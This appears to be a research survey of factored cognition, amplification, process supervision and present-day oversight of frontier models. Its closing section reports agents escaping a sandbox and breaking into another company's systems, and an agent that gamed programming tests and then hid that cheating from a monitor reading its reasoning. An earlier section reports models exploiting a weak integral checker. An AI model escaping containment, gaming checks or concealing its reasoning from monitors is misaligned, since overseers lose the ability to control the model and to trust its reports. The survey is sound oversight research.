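Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so the team used indirect measures. They cut the written reasoning short and checked whether the model already gave the same answer. If so, it had not needed the later steps. They also had a model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the steps after it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model being tested had probably ignored its written reasoning.

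The remaining two tests put a misleading cue in the prompt. In one, the right answer to every worked example was option A, and in the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either cue, so a drop in accuracy meant that something unstated had influenced the model.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
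| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when all examples had answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Writing subquestions made the model's answer much more sensitive to inserted mistakes, even in a single text. It did not reduce the influence of the user's suggestion, which was strongest under chain-of-thought decomposition. Only separate contexts reduced that influence, because a suggestion cannot affect a call that doesn't include it. Some influence remained under factored decomposition, probably because the calls that choose the subquestions and the final answer still include the suggestion. The option-A test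 showed no clear difference between the methods.

Separate contexts also explain why factored decomposition scored 4.2 points below chain of thought. A call that receives only "When did the band form?" has no way to tell which band is meant. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that were unanswerable on their own, then repeated them without fixing them. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of chain of thought's improvement over that baseline.

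When the prompt is misleading, factored decomposition is about 73% accurate and chain of thought about 65%, calculated by subtracting the losses in the last row from normal accuracy. If users often reveal what they believe, and are often wrong, factored decomposition could be more accurate as well as more faithful.

Greater reliance on written steps also makes the system more fragile if nobody reads them. A single inserted mistake changed a third of the answers under factored decomposition, and the model's own mistakes would presumably do the same. A reader can make use of this sensitivity, because correcting a step is likely to correct the answer.

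The study tested only one model and used only multiple-choice questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not know whether training a model to divide questions would reduce the loss of accuracy. They also did not test whether people who read the more faithful reasoning were better at detecting wrong answers.

### A million moves without an error

Repeating each step and taking a vote can make a chain of dependent steps more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution were reliable only up to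 five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it for one move per call. Each call received a general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Every move in the final solution was correct.

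Suppose that each call is right with probability p and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then gains a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this probability to the power of the number of steps gives the probability that the whole solution is right. If one call in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance that all million moves are right, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

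The size of the steps matters because votes must agree on everything a call produces. If each call made 10,000 moves, two answers would rarely match, and the expected cost under the formula would be more than 10,000 times that of making one move per call. Errors were still correlated when the steps were small. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these shared errors. Without that filter, the result would have been less secure than the formula suggests.

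The puzzle suits this method unusually well. People supplied the strategy, although language models often suggest the same one when asked. Each call can work from the current positions of the disks without reading the history, whereas the programmers in Ought's relay inherited ever longer notes and code. The strategy also determines every move, so the researchers knew all the right answers in advance and used them to measure error rates and choose the cheapest suitable model before the full run.

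Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, or carrying out a plan, from insight, or finding one, and they set out to test execution. In a preliminary trial, they also had models propose and vote on ways to divide multiplications of large numbers, and they call the results promising. They consider it an open question which important problems can't be divided this finely or would take too much computation to divide.

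### Divisions that the model chooses

Recursive language models leave the division of the input to the model, which writes its own programs to split it up and call other models on the pieces. Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls they allowed. At level 0, the model could write programs but not call other models. At level 1, it could call ordinary models, and at higher levels the models it called could also write programs and call other models.

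| Levels of calls allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries in a long list | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about a large program | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about a large program | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Deeper recursion clearly helped GPT-5 on the pairs task, though the test had only 20 questions. GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it read the list directly. The task requires comparing almost every pair of entries, and a program can loop over the pairs and send each comparison to another model. Each comparison needs little context, so the task is close to ideal for division.

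Dividing questions about a large program helped less, and Qwen3-Coder did best on them without calling other models. It often made syntax errors in its programs, which models further down the tree repeated. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports similar trouble, with redundant calls, broken output formats and very long running times. These results fit Shah's condition that each larger group must do at least slightly better than the one before. GPT-5 met this condition on one task through three levels, but Qwen3-Coder did not meet it consistently on either task.

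Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of human help by giving the model hints on how to divide problems from LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made of interdependent parts.

| | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| Recursive, without hints | 50.6% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

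Without hints, the recursive method did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone in mathematics and computer science, but with hints it did better in both. The model could evidently do most of the parts once someone had shown it how to divide the problem, so much of the difficulty was in finding the division. The gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret, because some may come from being able to run programs.

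In a separate test, examples of good divisions improved GPT-5's performance even when they came from unrelated tasks. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first division, but the quality of the first division still affected the result. Skill at dividing problems therefore seems at least partly general, which is more encouraging than Ought's finding that its participants' tactics were specific to the music-review game.

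### One model against several at equal cost

A system that makes ten calls to a language model uses more computation than one that makes a single call, and might do better for that reason alone. Researchers have tried to separate this effect from the effect of dividing the question by comparing a single model with groups of "agents", which are model calls that have separate prompts and exchange messages.

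*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single model with five multi-agent designs, each given the same number of tokens for thinking, on questions that require combining several facts about the world. In the design closest to factored cognition, a planner proposed roughly independent subtasks, workers solved them in parallel, and another call combined the results. The other designs passed work along a chain of workers, assigned roles such as fact finder and sceptic, held a debate, or picked the best of several independent answers.

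At 500 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 38.0% for debate, 37.6% for the chain and 34.2% for parallel subtasks. Tran and Kiela found that the single model was the best, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. Parallel subtasks may have done poorly because one fact in such questions often determines what to look up next.

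Among the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% with the chain and 60% as a single model on one set of questions. Tran and Kiela caution that Gemini's token budget is an unreliable control, because a single call tended to produce much less visible thinking than the budget allowed, while several calls together produced more.

They also offer a theoretical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single model has in its context, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. A message cannot contain more information about Y than the context it came from, so

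I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect reasoner with C would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reasoner with only M. Real models are not perfect reasoners, and they often overlook relevant material in long or noisy texts. Messages that leave out the noise can then help, which may explain why recursive language models did so well on long inputs.

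Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *PACE* from a broader audit of nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times, for instance with a majority vote over its answers. On average, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points below single-model baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

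One study in the audit, by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows the effect clearly. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others' messages, was right 74.7% of the time. Discussion therefore lowered accuracy while using more tokens. If a model's answer is as long as the prompt, one further round in which each of the five agents reads the other four agents' answers uses as many tokens as about 15 additional independent answers.

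These comparisons are stricter than iterated amplification requires, because amplification is allowed to use extra computation to outperform one copy of the model. A majority vote can already do that without dividing the question. Many of the systems in the audit also gave every agent the same question and information, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of dividing questions.

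Factored cognition concerns cases in which each helper has only part of the information. Suppose three people each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and must determine whether the sum is odd. Anyone who knows only one or two of the bits can only guess the answer, so they cannot judge whether their own part matters. The group can succeed only if everyone reports their bit accurately and someone combines all three. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open-weight model on Hidden Profile, a task in which agents hold different pieces of evidence. The agents that debated did worse than random guessing among the four options. Dividing the evidence made communication necessary, but the agents did not communicate well enough. The result comes from one model, so it may not hold for stronger ones.

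### Better answers and better oversight

In all of these experiments, researchers scored the system against known answers. Someone overseeing a model on a task too hard to judge would not have those answers, and would need to use the division to tell when a particular answer is wrong. A system can improve its answers without making their errors easier to find. For example, the programs that recursive language models write may launch so many calls that a person could need longer to check them than to attempt the question.

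Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps would make AI systems safer, because each call has a limited view and a clear purpose that people can audit. They did not test this. A limited view also prevents each call from detecting what the whole system is doing, which was Yudkowsky's worry about a tree of well-meaning helpers. A call that moves one disk correctly doesn't show whether the overall strategy is good.

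The faithfulness study is the most relevant to oversight, and its trade-off is consistent with Tran and Kiela's inequality. When separate calls communicate only through short messages, each call lacks whatever the messages omit, which tends to lower accuracy. But an overseer can read everything that passes between the calls. Producing a record that a person can follow may therefore require some loss of accuracy. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how many more errors people would catch.

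Few experiments have measured whether dividing a question helps people check a model's answer. Reppert and colleagues cite one by Xie and colleagues (2022), in which people could ask a question-answering model subquestions and see its replies. This helped them judge when the model's answer to the full question was correct, so the division was useful even if it did not improve the answer.

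## Training models on the results of longer or assisted reasoning

The prompting experiments tested amplification without distillation. Researchers have also trained language models on answers they reached by reasoning at length or by following a procedure with several model calls. These training loops resemble iterated amplification, but most of them use an external checker to define a good answer, so they work only on tasks that have one. Christiano and colleagues relied on H's choices instead.

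### Self-taught reasoning

In *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and a large set of questions with known answers. In each round, they prompted the model with about ten worked examples, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the original model on them, and used the resulting model for the next round.

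A model learns nothing this way from questions it always gets wrong. For those questions, the researchers put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had been written without help.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, the final model scored 72.5%. GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained to answer directly, and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the loop reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct training. When the model practised addition without hints, it was generally poor at adding n-digit numbers until it could add numbers with n − 1 digits. X had learned the powers of a permutation in similar stages.

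The amplifier here is the same model with room to write out its reasoning, without dividing the question among copies. The filter is also part of the amplification, because it makes the training examples better than the model's average attempt. The model learns to produce the reasoning along with the answer, so it still has to reason at length after training. Zelikman and colleagues cite expert iteration as their inspiration, and their known answers serve the same purpose as the result of a Go game.

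A right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly on half the questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are right and pass the filter, so about 17% of the kept attempts contain unsound reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, the share is a third. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out bad reasoning in such settings an open problem. They also tried sampling more varied attempts to find more right answers, but this let through more faulty reasoning, and the model's written steps for addition became meaningless.

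### Slow procedures distilled into direct answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trained a model without known answers. In their terms, borrowed from psychology, System 1 is a direct answer and System 2 is any procedure that writes intermediate text or calls the model several times. They ran System 2 procedures on unlabelled questions with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and kept only consistent answers. For most tasks, this meant sampling several times and taking the majority answer. They then trained the same model to give these answers without intermediate steps.

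One of the procedures, Branch-Solve-Merge, is close to factored evaluation. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023) describes how a model divides a task into subtasks, solves them independently and combines the results. To compare two replies to a user, the model lists criteria, judges the replies on each one, and merges the scores. This takes five to six times as much computation as a direct judgment. Yu and colleagues kept a verdict for training only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. The distilled judge wrote four tokens per comparison, and on a separate test it agreed with human experts more often than the divided procedure did in all eight categories. On reasoning questions, agreement was 55% for the original model, 65% for the divided procedure and 71% for the distilled judge.

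This is one round of amplification and distillation, with the model acting as H. The distilled judge probably outperformed the procedure it learned from because the filter had removed that procedure's least reliable verdicts. Voting had a similar effect on a simpler task, joining the last letters of words. The model scored 30% when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question in a separate call. After distillation it scored 98%, or 87.5% without the consistency filter. Distilling majority votes over direct answers raised the score to 69.5%, so much of the gain did not depend on rephrasing.

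Distillation failed on GSM8K, where the model had to give the final number without writing out its reasoning. This fits the warning by Evans and colleagues that some computations do not compress into a single call. But the training answers were also poor. They were chosen by majority vote and only 57% were right, which shows that agreement can be a weak substitute for a checker.

Yu and colleagues expect that running this training loop continuously will be a fruitful research direction. In a second round, the distilled judge would apply the criteria, and dividing the comparison would have to improve on the judge's direct judgments, which distillation would already have made better. Errors common to all the samples would pass the filter every time, just as they survive voting in a large tree. Zelikman and colleagues had also suggested replacing known answers with majority votes, which would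 give their method the same problem.

### Practice on easier problems

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) trained models to solve integrals by having them practise on easier ones, which they describe as recursive problem decomposition. A model writes simpler variants of a hard integral, then simpler variants of those, and trains on the resulting tree by reinforcement learning. A program checks each solution numerically on short intervals around five random points and accepts it if the values agree to within 1%.

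The training algorithm, which comes from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics, samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of solution i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight solutions are correct and receive a reward of 1, each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. A model with 1% accuracy gets all eight wrong about 92% of the time. Easier variants of the problem give it some correct solutions to learn from.

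A three-billion-parameter Llama model went from 1% to 82% on 100 university-level integrals after training on about 5,000 variants of ten problems. When Simonds and Yoshiyama trained it on only the ten original problems, its accuracy never exceeded 3% and soon fell to zero. A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. It reached the headline result of 90% after further practice on variants of each exam question it had missed. This score counts a question as solved if any solution during 100 training steps was right, whereas a candidate in the exam has no checker to pick out the right solution.

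In one of the paper's examples, the original problem and its successive variants are the integrals of

(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) → x²/(x⁴ + 1) → 1/(x² + 1) → 1/x²

The variants are exercises, and their answers are not combined to solve the first integral. Their closest counterpart in the 2018 experiments is therefore the gradual increase in puzzle size, not H's division of questions. The variants are not always easier than the original problem. The denominator of the first integral equals (x² + 1)², so the first and third problems are identical, and the second is harder than both. Unsuitable variants wasted computation but did little other harm, because the checker gave no reward for failed solutions. Early models exploited weaknesses in the checker by submitting the integration symbol as the solution.

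| Training loop | What improves on the model's direct answers | What the model learns | What decides which answers are good | Division of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | H working with copies of X | The combined answer | H's choices | Yes |
| Self-taught reasoning | Written reasoning, with hints after failures | Reasoning and answer | Known answers | No |
| Distilling slow procedures | One or more extra steps or calls | The answer alone, in most cases | Agreement between samples | Only in *Branch-Solve-Merge* |
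| Practice on variants | Easier problems and repeated attempts | Solutions that pass the check | Numerical integration | No |

### The argument for supervising process

Known answers and numerical checks are forms of outcome supervision. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, Ought, 2022) argues against relying on them. One example is a system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. With outcome supervision, developers train the system to choose actions that led to good returns. With process supervision, they train it to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to examine them thoroughly. In a mixed approach, the system would imitate human decisions but use an opaque predictor of returns to choose among options that look equally good.

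The short-term argument for process supervision is that it lets developers apply machine learning where they have no outcomes to train on, such as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. In the long term, Ought expected it to help avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game their outcome measures. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces the idea mainly to Christiano and gives a newer name for it, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer considers an action's long-term consequences before approving it, but the model earns no reward for bringing those consequences about.

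Process supervision is difficult because someone has to understand the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give the example of designing a computer chip's layout. A program can score a finished layout by its power consumption and area, but judging each design choice requires detailed expert knowledge. They suggest amplification and debate as ways to give supervisors that understanding, so process supervision may depend on progress in dividing hard questions.

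### Two experiments with mathematics problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one example, the model correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but only after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

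One version of the model used the self-taught reasoning method without hints and learned only from final answers. Another was trained to imitate human solutions. At test time, each wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model learns from human judgments of each step.

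| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

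Learning from final answers gave nearly as many right answers and needed only one to four tokens of human input per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. It led to more faulty reasoning, but how much more is uncertain. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if both human raters had to find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if only one did.

Unexpectedly, the outcome reward model's predictions matched the human judgments of steps 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize sound steps more easily than it can work out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere a bad step can improve the result, as when an assistant gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

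Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 human judgments of steps in 75,000 solutions to harder problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a version of GPT-4 on these judgments as a process reward model and used it to choose among many solutions to each problem. A solution's score was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. The chosen solutions were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, the process reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

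The reward models in that comparison had different training data, so the team also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them. The models trained on judgments of individual steps again did better. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team had too few step labels to see this advantage, and Lightman's results for small datasets support that explanation. They concluded that, at least in mathematics, process supervision was safer and more effective.

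However, Lightman and colleagues depended on known answers. They used the answers to find convincing wrong solutions, which were the most informative ones to label, and they showed the answers to the labelers. Each labeler also read the solution from the beginning instead of judging an isolated step. The experiment therefore shows that detailed feedback is valuable when people can follow the whole argument, but not that people could supply such feedback on a problem beyond their understanding. The researchers also used the reward models only to select solutions and did not train the model that wrote them.

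### Reinforcement learning on checkable results

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable results has been central to training them. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) explain that a verifier scores the finished solution and the score serves as the reward. They report that R1 learned to plan, reflect on its work and correct itself with only a modest amount of training data. The training did not require people to label the model's steps or divide its problems.

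Self-taught reasoning already contained the main elements of this method: long attempts, a check on the result, and training on the attempts that succeeded. If a model learns to divide problems, it does so because this leads to more right answers, and nothing in the training favors parts that a person could judge.

Step-by-step supervision has also proved hard to extend. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that human labels are expensive, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a process reward model can exploit its flaws instead of reasoning better. For agents, models that take a series of actions, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). This method still scores each step,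 but because it depends on outcomes, it loses the advantage Ought had claimed for tasks without them.

Two of these papers propose ways to avoid the cost of labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution is right, and aims for the model to get better at checking individual steps too. This builds on the effect Uesato and colleagues saw in their outcome reward model, and it works only if the validity of the steps determines the outcome. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with automatic checks that each operation in a program returns the declared type of result. Such a check could confirm that a cost estimate is a number, but not that it is realistic.

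None of this provides a training signal for choosing between two transit plans. Developers can train a model on mathematics and programming and hope that its skills carry over, but the reward does not measure whether they do. If developers use another model to judge the plans, they face the problem from Google DeepMind's debate experiments, in which the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

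### A planner that divides tasks for a weaker judge

Mai and colleagues propose combining reinforcement learning with decomposition. They assume developers already have a human-level model aligned with people's values, and they use it to train a stronger model, the planner.

1. The planner divides a hard task into subtasks.
2. The human-level model solves each subtask and scores the solution.
3. The planner combines the partial solutions into a complete one.
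4. A rule-based verifier checks whether the complete solution is correct.
5. The planner trains on the verifier's score plus the sum of the scores for the parts.

Developers also keep retraining the human-level model on people's judgments, so that changes in human values reach the planner. In iterated amplification, H divides tasks and combines the results, but here the stronger model does both. Mai and colleagues consider this work too hard for people on complex tasks.

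This assumes what they call part-to-complete generalization, meaning that if the partial solutions agree with human values, the planner will learn to combine them into a whole that does too. Their example of how this can fail is an assistant that has to book a restaurant for a group. Its three functions, all acceptable, ask a guest for preferences, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. A good program calls them in that order, but a bad one books a table at every restaurant that any guest likes before looking for one that suits everyone. If five guests each like three restaurants, it makes 15 bookings.

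Yudkowsky's objection to amplification was similar, but the assumption matters more here because H no longer combines the answers and the human-level model sees only the parts. Mai and colleagues argue that a planner would struggle to exploit this arrangement because it would have to pass many independent checks at once. Their example suggests otherwise, since the bad booking program passes the check on every part.

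They suggest three remedies. The first is to restrict how the planner may combine parts. Forbidding loops within loops, for instance, would rule out the bad program, but not a program with a single loop that books each guest's first choice. The second is to keep subtasks close to the limit of what the human-level model can judge, because very simple subtasks leave more of the important decisions to the combining step. This is a good argument against dividing work as finely as possible, as Meyerson and colleagues did with the Tower of Hanoi. The third is to have the human-level model judge a summary of the complete solution, which has the same weakness as judging a novel from a condensed version.

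The reward is also flawed because it encourages the planner to add easy subtasks. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a planner that creates ten easy subtasks can earn up to ten points for them but only one for a correct solution. Averaging the scores would remove the incentive to add subtasks, but not the incentive to choose ones that the human-level model finds easy to approve.

The proposal still needs a verifier for the complete solution. It could work for a difficult program with reliable tests, where the verifier checks that the program runs correctly and the human-level model checks that its parts are acceptable. It would be much less useful for a transit plan, where no rule can determine whether the answer is right. Mai and colleagues present their method as a roadmap and report no experiments. They suggest testing the assumption by having non-experts give feedback on the parts of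 tasks that require expert knowledge. Experts could then judge the complete solutions, so the test would measure generalization from parts to complete solutions only on tasks that some people can judge as a whole.

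## Oversight of frontier models today and the reasons given for the choice

An automatic check can confirm an integral, but not that medical advice is sensible or that an agent stayed within its instructions. For tasks without such a check, the developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) combine several kinds of supervision. They describe these methods in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and in safety frameworks and research agendas. The descriptions are often brief, so developers may also use methods that the documents leave out.

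### Human preferences, written principles and model graders

Developers still train reward models on human comparisons, but models now supply much of the judgment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists as training methods human feedback, training on selected character traits, and the method from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). In that method, a model answers a request, criticizes its answer using a written principle, rewrites it, and trains on the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and a reward model is trained on those comparisons. Rewriting an answer and training on the result is close to amplification and distillation, with written principles doing part of H's work, except that nobody divides the question into subquestions.

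OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) also starts from written rules. The model learns the text of OpenAI's safety policies and reasons about them before it answers. A grader model given the relevant policy scores the answer without seeing the reasoning. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) mentions rewards from automatic checks and from models that generate assessments. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the graders in OpenAI's reinforcement learning as language models that score transcripts, and these scores feed into the reward.

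Google DeepMind's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sets a more ambitious goal, which it calls "amplified oversight". People with AI assistance should judge a model's output as well as someone who understood all the model's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. Like HCH, this describes an ideal judgment without specifying how to obtain it. The main worked example is debate, so decomposition remains mainly where debaters narrow a dispute to one claim. The agenda describes what researchers hope to use and does not establish that Google trains Gemini this way.

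### Grading an answer in parts

Decomposition is easier to find inside individual graders. A rubric is a list of separate criteria for a good answer. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI collected 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grader model reads the conversation and the answer, and decides for one criterion at a time whether the answer meets it. The score is then

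points for the criteria met / sum of all positive points

Suppose a user reports chest pain. The rubric gives 8 points for advising an emergency call, 4 for asking about other symptoms, and −6 for suggesting that the user wait until morning. An answer that only advises the call scores 8/12, or 67%. If it adds that waiting until morning would also be fine, it scores 2/12, or 17%.

Grading with this rubric is factored evaluation with a single level. The grader makes a small judgment for each criterion but reads the whole answer every time. Nobody has to work out how to divide the evaluation during grading, because physicians chose the criteria beforehand, much as the experts in Ought's film-review study chose the subclaims. A rubric also has the weakness that Leike and colleagues saw in any incomplete list of things to check.

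OpenAI used *HealthBench* to measure models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train them, and compared two ways of combining the criteria. In one, a judge assessed each criterion separately and a program added up the points. In the other, the judge received all the criteria at once and gave a single score. The criteria evidently helped, but training on the judge's single score produced better models overall than training on the sum. The experiments used a small model, so a stronger one might behave differently.

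Fact checking can be divided in a similar way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a two-step grader. One model call lists the factual claims in an answer. Further calls then check the claims in batches of ten. Each of these calls receives the full prompt and answer, searches the web, and marks each claim as true, false or unsure.

Google DeepMind's version separates the claims more thoroughly. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues have a model split an answer into single facts and rewrite each one to make sense alone. In "He moved there in 1911", for example, the model replaces "He" with the person's name and "there" with the city. The model then drops facts irrelevant to the question, searches Google several times for each remaining one, and decides whether the results support it. The rewriting step avoids the unanswerable subquestions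 that Radhakrishnan and colleagues encountered.

This grader agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with the grader in 76. The grader also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

Checking claims one by one rewards an answer that makes a single safe claim, so Wei and colleagues added a target number of facts, K. If S facts have support and N do not, then

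precision P = S / (S + N), recall R = min(S / K, 1), score = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with 20 supported facts, 5 unsupported ones and a target of 64 has a precision of 80%, a recall of about 31% and a score of about 45%. The formula penalizes short answers but counts all facts equally, so a biography that omitted its subject's presidency could recover the lost points with three facts about his school. These graders therefore work best where the parts matter separately, and judging the answer as a whole requires another method.

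### Watching what the model does and writes

Developers increasingly supervise models that work for hours with software tools, and such a model can give a good final answer after behaving unacceptably along the way. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring.

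Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system's classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they flag something, automated investigators examine the tool use, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the responsible teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes a layer of reviewer models between the classifiers and the investigators.

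This arrangement applies a check that uses few resources to everything, and more resource-intensive checks only to what the first one flags. The overseer also sees more at each step, from the activity at one token to the entire transcript, whereas in factored evaluation the overseer sees less at each step.

OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the expanded system. According to Business Today, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Since OpenAI had built the system with that incident in mind, an event in September is better evidence of how well it works. A model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

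Monitoring of this kind depends heavily on the model's chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied an agent that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without fixing the program. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of these cheats, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With strong enough training pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

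OpenAI therefore tries not to reward or penalize the reasoning itself. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's training guidelines include hiding the step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, which reviewed the evidence from outside, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

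OpenAI now leaves a model's written reasoning unrewarded so that it remains useful as evidence. This conflicts with the simple form of process supervision, which rewards each step of that reasoning. The two approaches are compatible if the rewarded steps are part of the work, such as messages between separate calls, and the model's private reasoning is not rewarded. But a model could then do its real thinking in private and write the messages to please the grader.

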